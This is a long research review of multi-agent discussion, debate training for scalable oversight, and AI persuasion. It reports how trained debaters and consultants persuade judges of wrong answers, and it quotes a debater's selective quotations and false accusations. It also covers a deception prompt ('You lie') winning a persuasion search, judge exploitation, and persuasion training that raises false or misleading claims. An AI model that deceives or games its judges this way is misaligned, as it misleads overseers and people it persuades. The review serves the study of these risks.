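| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

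Discussion never beat self-correction here, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. For the other two models, the comparison is good evidence that reading their peers' responses did not help.

#### Three ways to fail

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three failure modes. One, which they call contextual fragility, is the loss of correct reasoning when the prompt fills up with other text. On GSM-Hard, Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers after reading its peers' responses. Peer pressure can't be the whole explanation, because in the noise condition, unrelated reasoning alone left Ministral 17 points below self-correction, compared with 27.6 points below after discussion.

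Sycophantic conformity means adopting the majority answer without independent thought. Bertalanič and Fortuna report rates of up to 85.5% in their main experiments, but the measure is misleading. In notes to their later tests, they define the rate as the share of all models whose answer matches the most common peer answer, whether or not the model changed its answer. A model that was right throughout therefore counts as sycophantic if most of its peers were right too. In the last round of one test, a reasoning model changed only 2.2% of its answers but had a "sycophancy" rate of 97.4%.

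Other figures from the same study show the effect of peers more clearly. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen copies that agreed on the most common answer reached 83.5% in discussion and 73.0% in self-correction, so reading one another's responses increased agreement. But Qwen abandoned correct answers at almost the same rate in both conditions, 6.9% in discussion and 6.2% in self-correction. Peers may have done more harm in other ways, such as by making models with wrong answers less likely to find the right one.

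The third failure mode, consensus collapse, occurs when some models in the group have the right answer but are outvoted. The researchers measure it with the oracle gap, the share of questions that at least one model got right minus the share that the group got right. In discussion on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 13.7 points for Qwen and 24.3 for Llama. It was larger in self-correction, at 21.0 and 41.7 points. With ten models and four options, at least one model will often be right by luck, and no voting rule can always identify that model.

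Bertalanič and Fortuna also blame the vote because Qwen's groups did worse than self-correction on MMLU-Hard even though the model's helpful switching rate was higher than its harmful one (18.9% against 12.9%). The calculation from the GLM-4.6 example suggests a simpler explanation. If about 60% of the individual answers were right, as they were at the end of the discussion, the helpful rate would need to be 1.5 times the harmful rate for gains to match losses. It was 1.47 times as high, so gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out before the vote.

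There is stronger evidence that discussion sometimes leads groups to abandon correct answers. Ministral groups solved 100 GSM-Hard items through self-correction but not through discussion. On 56% of those items, most of the group had the right answer before the discussion started.

### When giving way is the right thing to do

Telling models to keep their answers when they disagree also prevents them from learning from one another. Not every switch to a peer's answer is sycophantic. Hao and colleagues examined 960 cases in which a model kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. Of these switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

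Hao and colleagues then told models to be more independent in the 20% of cases where they seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could have been positive. In another test, they used the answer key to give the instruction only to models that had started with the right answer. Among those at highest risk of switching, accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The instruction evidently makes models more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong, and outside an experiment there is no answer key to show which models should receive it.

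Li and colleagues calculated how accuracy would change if models never gave way. In 6,525 recorded discussions, they replaced the group's final majority answer with its first one. This prevented 251 changes from right to wrong but also prevented 804 changes from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The models had not been told to resist, and models given a real instruction would still give way sometimes. Still, the calculation shows that such an instruction would improve accuracy in groups like these only if it blocked bad arguments much more effectively than good ones.

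Their results also complicate the case for self-correction. Across 12 sets of multiple-choice experiments, groups of three that revised their answers privately were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than groups that discussed them. Much of the difference came from ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Discussion helped partly by getting these groups to settle on an answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna used groups of ten and broke ties by the models' stated confidence, so their groups depended less on discussion to reach an answer. In an exception to their general finding, a mixed group of Llama and Ministral models scored 62% on GSM-Hard after discussion and 50% after self-correction, although this came from a single run of 100 problems.

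A debater who won't concede seems to do less damage when a judge makes the decision. In a discussion, models that refuse to change their answers leave the group with its first answer. In a judged debate, both can hold out to the end and the judge can still choose the right answer. When Yao and colleagues added a judge to a pair of Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 66.6% to 71.1%, though the models had no assigned sides and some of the gain may simply have come from breaking ties.

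## How does training to win debates change the way a model argues?

Rewarding a debater for winning should make it less willing to concede, but neither of the two main studies reports how often the trained models conceded. The evidence is mostly about the force and style of their arguments. The first researchers to train language models to win debates used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training clearly made their debaters more convincing, and the transcripts give some idea of how.

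### One model arguing for both answers

Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment at Anthropic used Claude 2 and questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. He reduced the options to the correct answer and one plausible wrong one. One model, the debater, read the passage and wrote an argument for each answer. Another model, the judge, read both arguments but not the passage. Software checked each quotation, and he instructed the judge to trust only the verified ones.

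Radhakrishnan asked only for opening statements, without replies, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Before training, he also checked that the debater would argue for wrong answers instead of refusing.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the judge's logits for the two answers, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the corresponding probabilities, the rewards for the two arguments were

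$$R_A=\ell_A-\ell_B=\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\qquad R_B=-R_A$$

If the judge gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the argument for A received a reward of 1.39 and the argument for B received −1.39. A narrow defeat brought a smaller penalty than a heavy one, so training encouraged the model to make the best possible case even for a wrong answer. The two rewards always summed to zero, so favouring one answer did not increase the model's total reward.

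The debater's Elo rating rose with training and rose further when Radhakrishnan added best-of-N sampling, so the two kinds of optimisation were not interchangeable. He also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and judged that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

One published debate is about where a character called Dan takes another, Blote, who is looking for a time machine. The correct answer is a prison, a place where people "do time". The trained debater argues for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, by quoting a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated" and Blote's remark that they must have reached the assembly area. All its quotations are genuine, but it leaves out the barred door they passed through.

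#### More convincing debaters, but not a more accurate judge

If training brings out better evidence for the truth, a judge should be right more often when both debaters are strong than when both are weak. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of this kind, which he thought was probably because the models of the time had limited abilities. The judge's accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but he was also training the judge on the correct answers. Those figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the increase reflects improvement in the judge rather than in the debaters. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67% throughout.

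Accuracy also depended heavily on the gap between the two debaters' ratings, so a sufficiently persuasive debater could often overcome the disadvantage of arguing for the wrong answer.

In Radhakrishnan's first experiments, which trained the debater but not the judge, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might look correct at first glance, but that a closer look favoured its own. An untrained model might make the same admission out of honesty, but here it helped the debater win. Because the debater used this formula specifically for wrong answers, a judge trained on the correct answers could have learned to treat it as evidence against the debater's answer. Radhakrishnan reports that the problem disappeared once he trained the judge in parallel. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and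 colleagues, 2026) still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge for debate training.

### How the New York University team trained its debaters

Arnesen and colleagues at New York University kept the hidden stories but gave each debater two speeches, and the second could answer the opponent's first. Their debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, was much smaller than Claude 2 and could take in a whole story.

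Training began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, in this case 2,574 debate speeches, 564 by people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. Ordinary instruction-following tasks were mixed in so that the model wouldn't forget its other skills. The researchers also fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence. Before that fine-tuning, the judge had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. The judge then stayed fixed while the debaters trained against it.

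To produce training data, the model debated a copy of itself. The researchers picked one side as the target and had it write two alternative opening speeches. The debate continued separately from each opening, and in each branch the target wrote two alternatives for its second speech. This produced four finished transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare: one pair of openings and one pair of second speeches from each branch.

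The score of a second speech was the judge's final confidence in the target's answer. The score of an opening speech was the average of that confidence over the two transcripts that contained it. For example, if one opening led to final confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other to 0.55 and 0.45, the openings would score 0.7 and 0.5. An opening's score therefore depended on how well the debate went afterwards, not just on how the opening sounded.

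#### From scores to a preference

To make DPO, their preference-training method, take account of how much better one speech was than another, Arnesen and colleagues borrowed the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. For speeches with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, the target preference is

$$P=\sigma\big(\gamma(r_0-r_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

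The constant $\gamma$ determines how strongly a difference in score counts, and the researchers set it to 7 for debate. For the two openings,

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(0.7-0.5)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}}\approx 0.80$$

The same formula gives about 0.94 for the pair of second speeches that scored 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.67 for the pair that scored 0.55 and 0.45.

The model being trained has its own preference between the two speeches, which depends on how much its weights have changed. Standard DPO increases $\Delta$, the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of speech 0's probability to speech 1's has grown since the start of training.

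The model's implied preference is $P_\theta=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two preferences:

$$-P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

This part of the loss is smallest when $P_\theta=P$, which means that $\beta\Delta=\gamma(r_0-r_1)$. For the two openings, $\Delta$ should therefore be $1.4/0.5=2.8$. Since $e^{2.8}$ is about 16, the loss reaches this minimum when the ratio of the better opening's probability to the worse one's is about 16 times what it was in the starting model. Standard DPO would set the target $P$ to 1, which no finite $\Delta$ can reach, so it would keep increasing the ratio however similar the speeches' scores were. The loss also includes a small term that raises the better speech's absolute probability.

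They also tested other ways of turning the judge's confidence into a score, including log-odds, which is essentially the reward Radhakrishnan had used. After one round of training, the log-odds model won 71% of debates against a model trained with standard DPO but only 42% against the model trained on plain confidence. With log-odds, moving a judge from 90% to 99% confidence raises the score as much as moving it from 50% to about 92%. Plain confidence gives a model less reason to keep adding arguments in debates it has nearly won.

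Each round of training used 1,252 questions, with each side as the target once, which gave 7,512 pairs. After the first round, the improved model generated new debates. The researchers pooled the old and new pairs and trained again, starting from the supervised model. The results below come from checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points during the second round.

### What the debaters learned

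Arnesen and colleagues tested the debaters on 433 questions. The fully trained model beat the supervised model in 82.5% of debates. Although training had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when both sides used the fully trained model than when both used the supervised one, a small but highly statistically significant gain ($p<10^{-6}$).

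Most visibly, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern without training, where stronger debaters from the same family of models used more verified quotations. A judge that cannot read the story learns more about it when debaters quote more, which may be the main reason accuracy rose. The same effect may explain why Radhakrishnan saw no clear gain, because the amount his debaters quoted stayed roughly constant during training. Claude 2 may already have quoted well and so had less room to improve than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

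Quoting more did not always improve the argument. Arnesen and colleagues published debates on two randomly selected questions, one about whether a man in a story wants to propose marriage or a temporary arrangement. A fully trained debater defending marriage ended both its speeches with a long passage about the man kicking a broken lift door, which has almost nothing to do with the question. The judge's prompt still marked the passage as a genuine quotation. The model may have learned from the reward that quoting is good in general, as well as how to choose quotations.

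Its opponent, another copy of the same model, stated twice in its opening speech that "Debater B's quote is not found in the text", before it could have seen anything the other side had written. Both times, it had just quoted the passage itself, and the passage was in the text. It repeated the accusation in its second speech and then quoted the disputed sentence again. This could be a garbled habit rather than a tactic, and one transcript cannot show how common it was. But training to win evidently did not remove false accusations from the model's arguments.

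#### The missing effect of rebuttal

The main theoretical argument for debate is that an opponent will expose false claims. Arnesen and colleagues looked for this effect and found little sign of it. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants read separately, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
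| Two consultants read together | 75% |
| Two debaters, who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of the advantage of debate over a single consultant came from showing the judge a case for each answer side by side. At most two points of that advantage could have come from the debaters' replies, and even those may reflect how the researchers had trained the models. In a separate experiment, the judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which allowed no replies, as after debates with two.

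Partisanship includes continuing to argue after the opponent has made a good point. If replies made no detectable difference to the verdict, the models learned little from the judge's reward about how to answer such points, and mainly learned to make a stronger case from the start.

Arnesen and colleagues let the supervised model choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. On the questions where it chose wrong, the judge was still right in 65.7% of debates in which the model had to defend both answers. The model could therefore supply evidence for a correct answer that it wouldn't have chosen, although the judge probably guessed correctly in some debates. The judge's accuracy on these harder questions also rose with the debaters' skill.

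### Training without an opponent

The consultants had the same base model, nearly the same supervised training and the same preference method, but the judge scored each one without seeing an argument for the other answer. Their win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

Even though half of the consultants were defending the correct answer, a 50% win rate can mean that training made them better at persuading the judge of wrong answers. If the judge's accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the rise in the win rate from 36% to 50% would mean that the judge accepted correct answers 68% of the time instead of 54%, and wrong answers 32% of the time instead of 18%. The consultants would have improved equally at arguing for true and false answers. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more skilled, but their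 judge had a strong tendency to agree with consultants, which Arnesen and colleagues had trained out of theirs.

The consultants also argued differently. The final model used 70% fewer quoted words than the supervised one, though this change was barely statistically significant. It was instructed to present material the judge had not yet seen, but 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The reward evidently gave it no incentive to comply. Consultants that quoted less won more often, even though the judge was instructed not to trust any claim without a quotation.

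Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, to test whether the models had learned generally good arguments or only what worked on one judge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suspect that the consultants were learning features that happened to convince the judge they had trained against. The difference is probably real but may be exaggerated, because the consultants' win rates varied less, and random error lowers a correlation more when there is less variation.

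Other work suggests that models trained to persuade can repeat themselves even when their audience replies. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, used reinforcement learning to train small models to raise a listener model's agreement with a claim. The listener replied after every turn, yet up to 12% of a persuader's eight-word sequences overlapped with its previous turn. The persuaders repeated themselves less when they also received a list of likely objections and predictions of how much the listener agreed with each.

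In their experiments, training a persuader against one listener sometimes reduced its effect on another. Without the added information, training raised a Qwen persuader's average effect on its training listener from 8.4 to 14.7 points of agreement, but lowered its effect on Phi-4, which it hadn't trained against, from 21.5 to 16.2. A Llama persuader had a larger effect on both listeners after the same training.

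#### Does the opponent matter during training?

The one-speech experiment allows a cleaner comparison because only the training differs. In both a one-speech debate and a pair of consultancies read together, the judge reads one speech for each answer, and neither speech responds to the other. Arnesen and colleagues found no difference in the judge's accuracy at the start of training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint.

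An opponent can therefore improve a model's arguments during training even if the model never replies to the opponent. One likely reason is that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so it earns less reward in a debate than in a consultancy, where there is no opponent.

An earlier test by the same group found no such difference. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) reported that debates and paired consultancies were about equally useful to the judge ($p=0.38$). But only one of the four debate models in that comparison had gone through preference training. The other three had only imitated transcripts, so they had never been rewarded for beating an opponent.

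### Imitation, reward and the choice of side

The 82.5% win rate was against a supervised model that had already learned from thousands of debate speeches, rather than one that was only prompted. Most of these speeches were by GPT-4-Turbo debaters whose arguments Khan and colleagues had selected for persuasiveness, so the supervised model was already partly optimised for winning before it received any reward of its own.

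According to samarnesen, Llama 2 and Mixtral were wordy and vague before fine-tuning, too friendly towards the other side, and argued like stereotypical high-school debaters who begin by greeting the judge. Fine-tuning on just 102 transcripts of human debates made them noticeably briefer, more combative and more inclined to cite evidence. Much of their willingness to attack an opponent may therefore have come from imitating people who were trying to win, and the later reward training may mainly have made them better at it.

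The transcripts published by Arnesen and colleagues include the original Llama 3, which was prompted to debate but not trained to. Asked to defend the claim that two characters in a story meet once, it described two encounters between them, argued that neither counted as a true meeting, and then presented a third as the only real one. It kept to its assigned side but gave its opponent evidence. It also used no marked quotations. The full effect of training, from the original model to the final debater, is probably larger than the 82.5% win rate suggests, but the study reports no win rate for the original model.

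The prompt also still determined which side the model argued after training, since both studies had the model argue for each answer to every question. Kenton and colleagues later trained critics with reinforcement learning, but this was a different test because it always rewarded opposition.

Neither study asked the trained debaters neutral questions to see whether their own opinions had changed. The studies therefore provide no evidence that the models came to believe the answers they defended, or that they would keep defending them without the prompt.

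### When the reward teaches nothing

A reward can also fail to change the model at all. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a model through prover–estimator debate, a more elaborate game designed to stop dishonest debaters from hiding a flaw in an argument too complicated for anyone to check.

In this game, a prover claims that an answer is correct and splits the claim into smaller ones. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken and splits that one, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, an honest prover can expect a positive reward and a dishonest one a negative reward, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and small errors in them don't change the overall answer.

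Guan and Hou used QuALITY questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Separate copies of each model played the prover and the estimator, and stronger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is its probability for a claim and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received at most about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

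Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative. That prover's KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs have moved from the original model's, was almost flat. The larger estimators were also erratic, and the larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

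Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives may be sound in theory but not learnable in practice. They argue that the problems made one another worse. Incoherent claims were hard to check, which made the rewards noisy. This noise made it harder for the estimator to become accurate, and an erratic estimator gave the prover no consistent mistakes to exploit.

This is a plausible account of why the training failed, but the experiment cannot show that the game itself caused the failure. The abstract describes agents converging on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator, but the flat KL divergence suggests that the smallest prover had hardly learned any strategy. Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale, yet the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power and shallow debates. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took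 four days.

Their provers were trained, but the smallest one still behaved much like a prompted model. Researchers comparing trained and prompted models therefore need evidence that training changed the model's behaviour, such as the 82.5% win rate that Arnesen and colleagues' debaters achieved against their own starting point. Arnesen and colleagues also gave their models a better chance to learn. The debaters could already produce a recognisable debate speech before they received any reward, and the judge's confidence was well calibrated, so even small improvements could be rewarded. Guan and Hou recommend a similar order for future attempts, in which researchers make the checks reliable, collect coherent examples from prompted models and train the estimator separately before the two models compete.

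## How much does prompting add to persuasiveness, and how much does training add?

Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters won 82.5% of debates against a version that had only learned to imitate transcripts. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement required training, since a better prompt or a filter for weak arguments might have produced some of it more easily. Other researchers have measured how well these simpler methods persuade model judges and people, and training does not always work better.

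### What each method can find

A model that is simply told to be persuasive argues as it normally would under that instruction. This involves no search, so the result depends on what the prompt's author thought to ask for.

To evolve a prompt, researchers try many instructions, keep the ones that win and have a model write variations on them. This can find strategies that nobody had thought of, if a prompt can describe them and the model can already carry them out. But the method selects instructions that work well on average, so it can't find the quotation that would decide a particular debate.

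Best-of-N sampling can find that quotation, because it searches among arguments about a single question. Its returns diminish quickly, however. Suppose each side makes one argument, and the judge ranks arguments exactly as the scorer does. The best of $N$ arguments then beats one fresh argument from the same model with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

because any of the $N+1$ arguments is equally likely to be the best. This gives 67% for two samples, 80% for four and 94% for 16, but only 97% for 32.

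Updating the weights is potentially the strongest method because its effects accumulate. After one round of training, arguments that used to be exceptional become ordinary, and the next round can select even better ones. A trick that the original model used once in 10,000 attempts could eventually become routine. This takes repeated rounds and an informative reward. A single round of training on the better of two arguments mainly teaches the model to produce at the first attempt what best-of-2 would have selected. The order from instruction to weight updates therefore reflects how much each method could add to persuasiveness, and all of them may add little in a particular experiment.

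### Better prompts for a model judge

Khan and colleagues improved their debaters' prompts by hand. The message confirming the assigned side, the private scratchpad and a description of the judging criteria each raised Claude 2.1's Elo rating, while GPT-4-Turbo benefited mainly from the scratchpad. They also showed Claude 2.1 transcripts of earlier debates with the winner marked. Eight transcripts helped slightly, but with 32 the model did worse than with none. Best-of-8 sampling clearly beat either number of transcripts.

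In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) automated the search with a method called DebateQD. The debaters argued about stories from QuALITY that the judge could not read. All the models were Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion weights, which stayed fixed throughout.

The search began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families. The rationality family included "You use logical deduction to win debates", and the deception family included "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in a tournament, Reedi and colleagues deleted the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote replacements based on the prompts that remained. Selecting within families stopped one style from taking over the population. In a family of deliberately inept strategies, they kept the lower-rated half instead, and its ratings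 fell as expected.

For comparison with the evolved prompts, Reedi and colleagues had a model write the same number from a few examples, with no feedback from debates. Leaving out the inept family, the evolved prompts had an average Elo rating of 544 and the others 412. This gap of 132 points corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. Reedi and colleagues call it a 32% gain, but the percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Although they present the comparison as in the spirit of best-of-N, it doesn't show that evolving a prompt is better than selecting among arguments for a particular question, which is what Khan and colleagues did.

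In an example run with the smallest model, the rationality prompts led for much of the search, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. This single run is weak evidence that a longer search might favour deception, at least against a judge that can't read the story.

#### Evolving for persuasion or for truth

Reedi and colleagues also ran the search with a different goal. Under the persuasion objective, a prompt gained rating points by winning, whether or not its side was correct. Under the truth objective, the two prompts in a debate formed a team, which succeeded if the judge chose the correct answer. The expected chance of success was

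$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_Q-R_T)/400}}$$

where $R_T$ is the team's rating and $R_Q$ the difficulty of the question, so a hard question counted like a strong opponent. This objective could in principle reward a prompt that makes debaters concede whenever the story contradicts their side.

The researchers calculated a generalisation gap for the 15 highest-rated prompts from each search, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used in the search minus its accuracy on new ones. The persuasion prompts had a smaller gap than the truth prompts in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.9 percentage points. The difference was 9.7 points with the largest model and three questions. With the middle-sized model and 100 questions, the truth prompts' gap was 1.6 points smaller.

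Reedi and colleagues conclude that competing to persuade produces more transferable reasoning than cooperating to find the truth. The gap between accuracy on the search questions and accuracy on new ones is a poor measure of this, because a prompt that had learned nothing would also have a gap close to zero. The truth search used the correct answers and could overfit to them, whereas the persuasion search did not use them. With only three questions, a single verdict also changes accuracy by 33 points. Accuracy on new questions is a better measure, and there the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts. This is still useful, since it means the search could often do without correct answers and lose no accuracy.

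### Selecting among arguments

The best-of-N results of Khan and colleagues come from the models of 2023 and early 2024, but they remain useful because several comparisons changed only the number of samples. GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, and the researchers later had two other models judge the same transcripts. These are the win rates of GPT-3.5-Turbo against a copy of itself that had only one attempt at each argument:

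| Samples per argument | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 62% | 64% | 59% |
| 16 | 77% | 73% | 64% |

Selection increased persuasiveness with every judge, not only the model that did the selecting. With 16 samples, however, the gain was largest when GPT-4-Turbo both selected and judged. Some of that gain may have been specific to GPT-4-Turbo, although it was also the best of the three judges at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

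More samples eventually stopped helping. GPT-4-Turbo debaters with 32 samples won 49.5% of debates against those with 16. Khan and colleagues also made the sampling more random for the debaters with 32 samples, which may have lowered the quality of their arguments.

They also compared selection with having debaters rewrite their drafts in response to a second model's criticism. Even when another model picked the most helpful of 16 critiques, GPT-4-Turbo's revised arguments won only 50.4% of debates against its unrevised ones. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 sampling beat the rewriting version in 56.6% of debates, so these models were evidently better at picking a good argument than at explaining how to improve one.

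#### Which side gains more

Selection made debaters better at defending both answers, but it helped more with the correct one. As a debater's overall rating rose, the gap between its ratings for defending the correct and incorrect answers widened, and judges became more accurate. Part of this trend comes from differences between the models compared, rather than from the amount of selection. The trend appeared with all three judges, but it was weaker when an untuned version of GPT-4 made the selections.

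In consultancy, by contrast, selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so those defending wrong answers had more room to improve, including by deception.

This explanation should apply to debaters too, since they were the same models. The likely difference is that a debater has an opponent. In a debate, better selection on the correct side also brings out quotations that damage the wrong side, whereas a consultant can leave those quotations out. When a consultant misled human judges, the most common reason was that the judges had failed to get the key evidence out of it. Judges were also less accurate in a separate test without verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The larger gain for the correct side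 may therefore not carry over to questions where nobody can verify the evidence.

### Persuading people

The results above all concern a model judge choosing between two answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models changed people's opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to promote and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

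Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned prompts. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can". Others included strategies from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Some of the psychological strategies were less effective than the basic prompt.

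The study also tested two methods that it groups together as "persuasion post-training". The first, supervised fine-tuning, updated the model's weights to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second, "reward modelling", left the persuader's weights unchanged and used best-of-N sampling. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

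| Change | Models | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for facts, instead of the basic prompt | All, averaged over the experiments | +2.29 | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| Selecting among replies | Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |

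The two Llama rows allow a clean comparison of selection and fine-tuning because Hackenburg and colleagues tested each model with neither method, with each one alone and with both, using the same kinds of issues and participants. Selection made the models more persuasive, but fine-tuning did not. Selection raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The abstract's claim that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% appears to refer to this improvement, which did not change the Llama model's weights.

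On commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. One would expect this limitation with best-of-N, but training that rewards new behaviour might not share it. The fine-tuning in this study only imitated existing conversations, so it provides little evidence of what reinforcement learning would do to a persuader.

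Indirect evidence suggests that training can make a model much more persuasive to people. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that were probably about the same size but trained differently. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than either the best prompt or selection produced. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

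#### Why accuracy fell

More persuasive conversations contained more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. A model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones. When prompted for facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

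The false claims themselves do not seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which produced more inaccurate claims but no significant change in persuasion. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This is fairly encouraging for someone who wants persuasive but honest debaters, because a penalty for false claims might reduce persuasiveness only slightly, provided it didn't also make the model offer fewer facts.

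A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that persuasiveness came from prompting or training.

### Training on an audience's choices

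El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, updated model weights based on what an audience preferred. They used two 8-billion-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the customers would say about both pitches. GPT-4o then compared the model's output with the original description, biography or article and flagged false or misleading claims. The results for text feedback were:

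| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Outputs flagged before training | Outputs flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric also became more common in both models' campaign statements.

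The trade-off is less clear-cut than it appears in the abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in win rate had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

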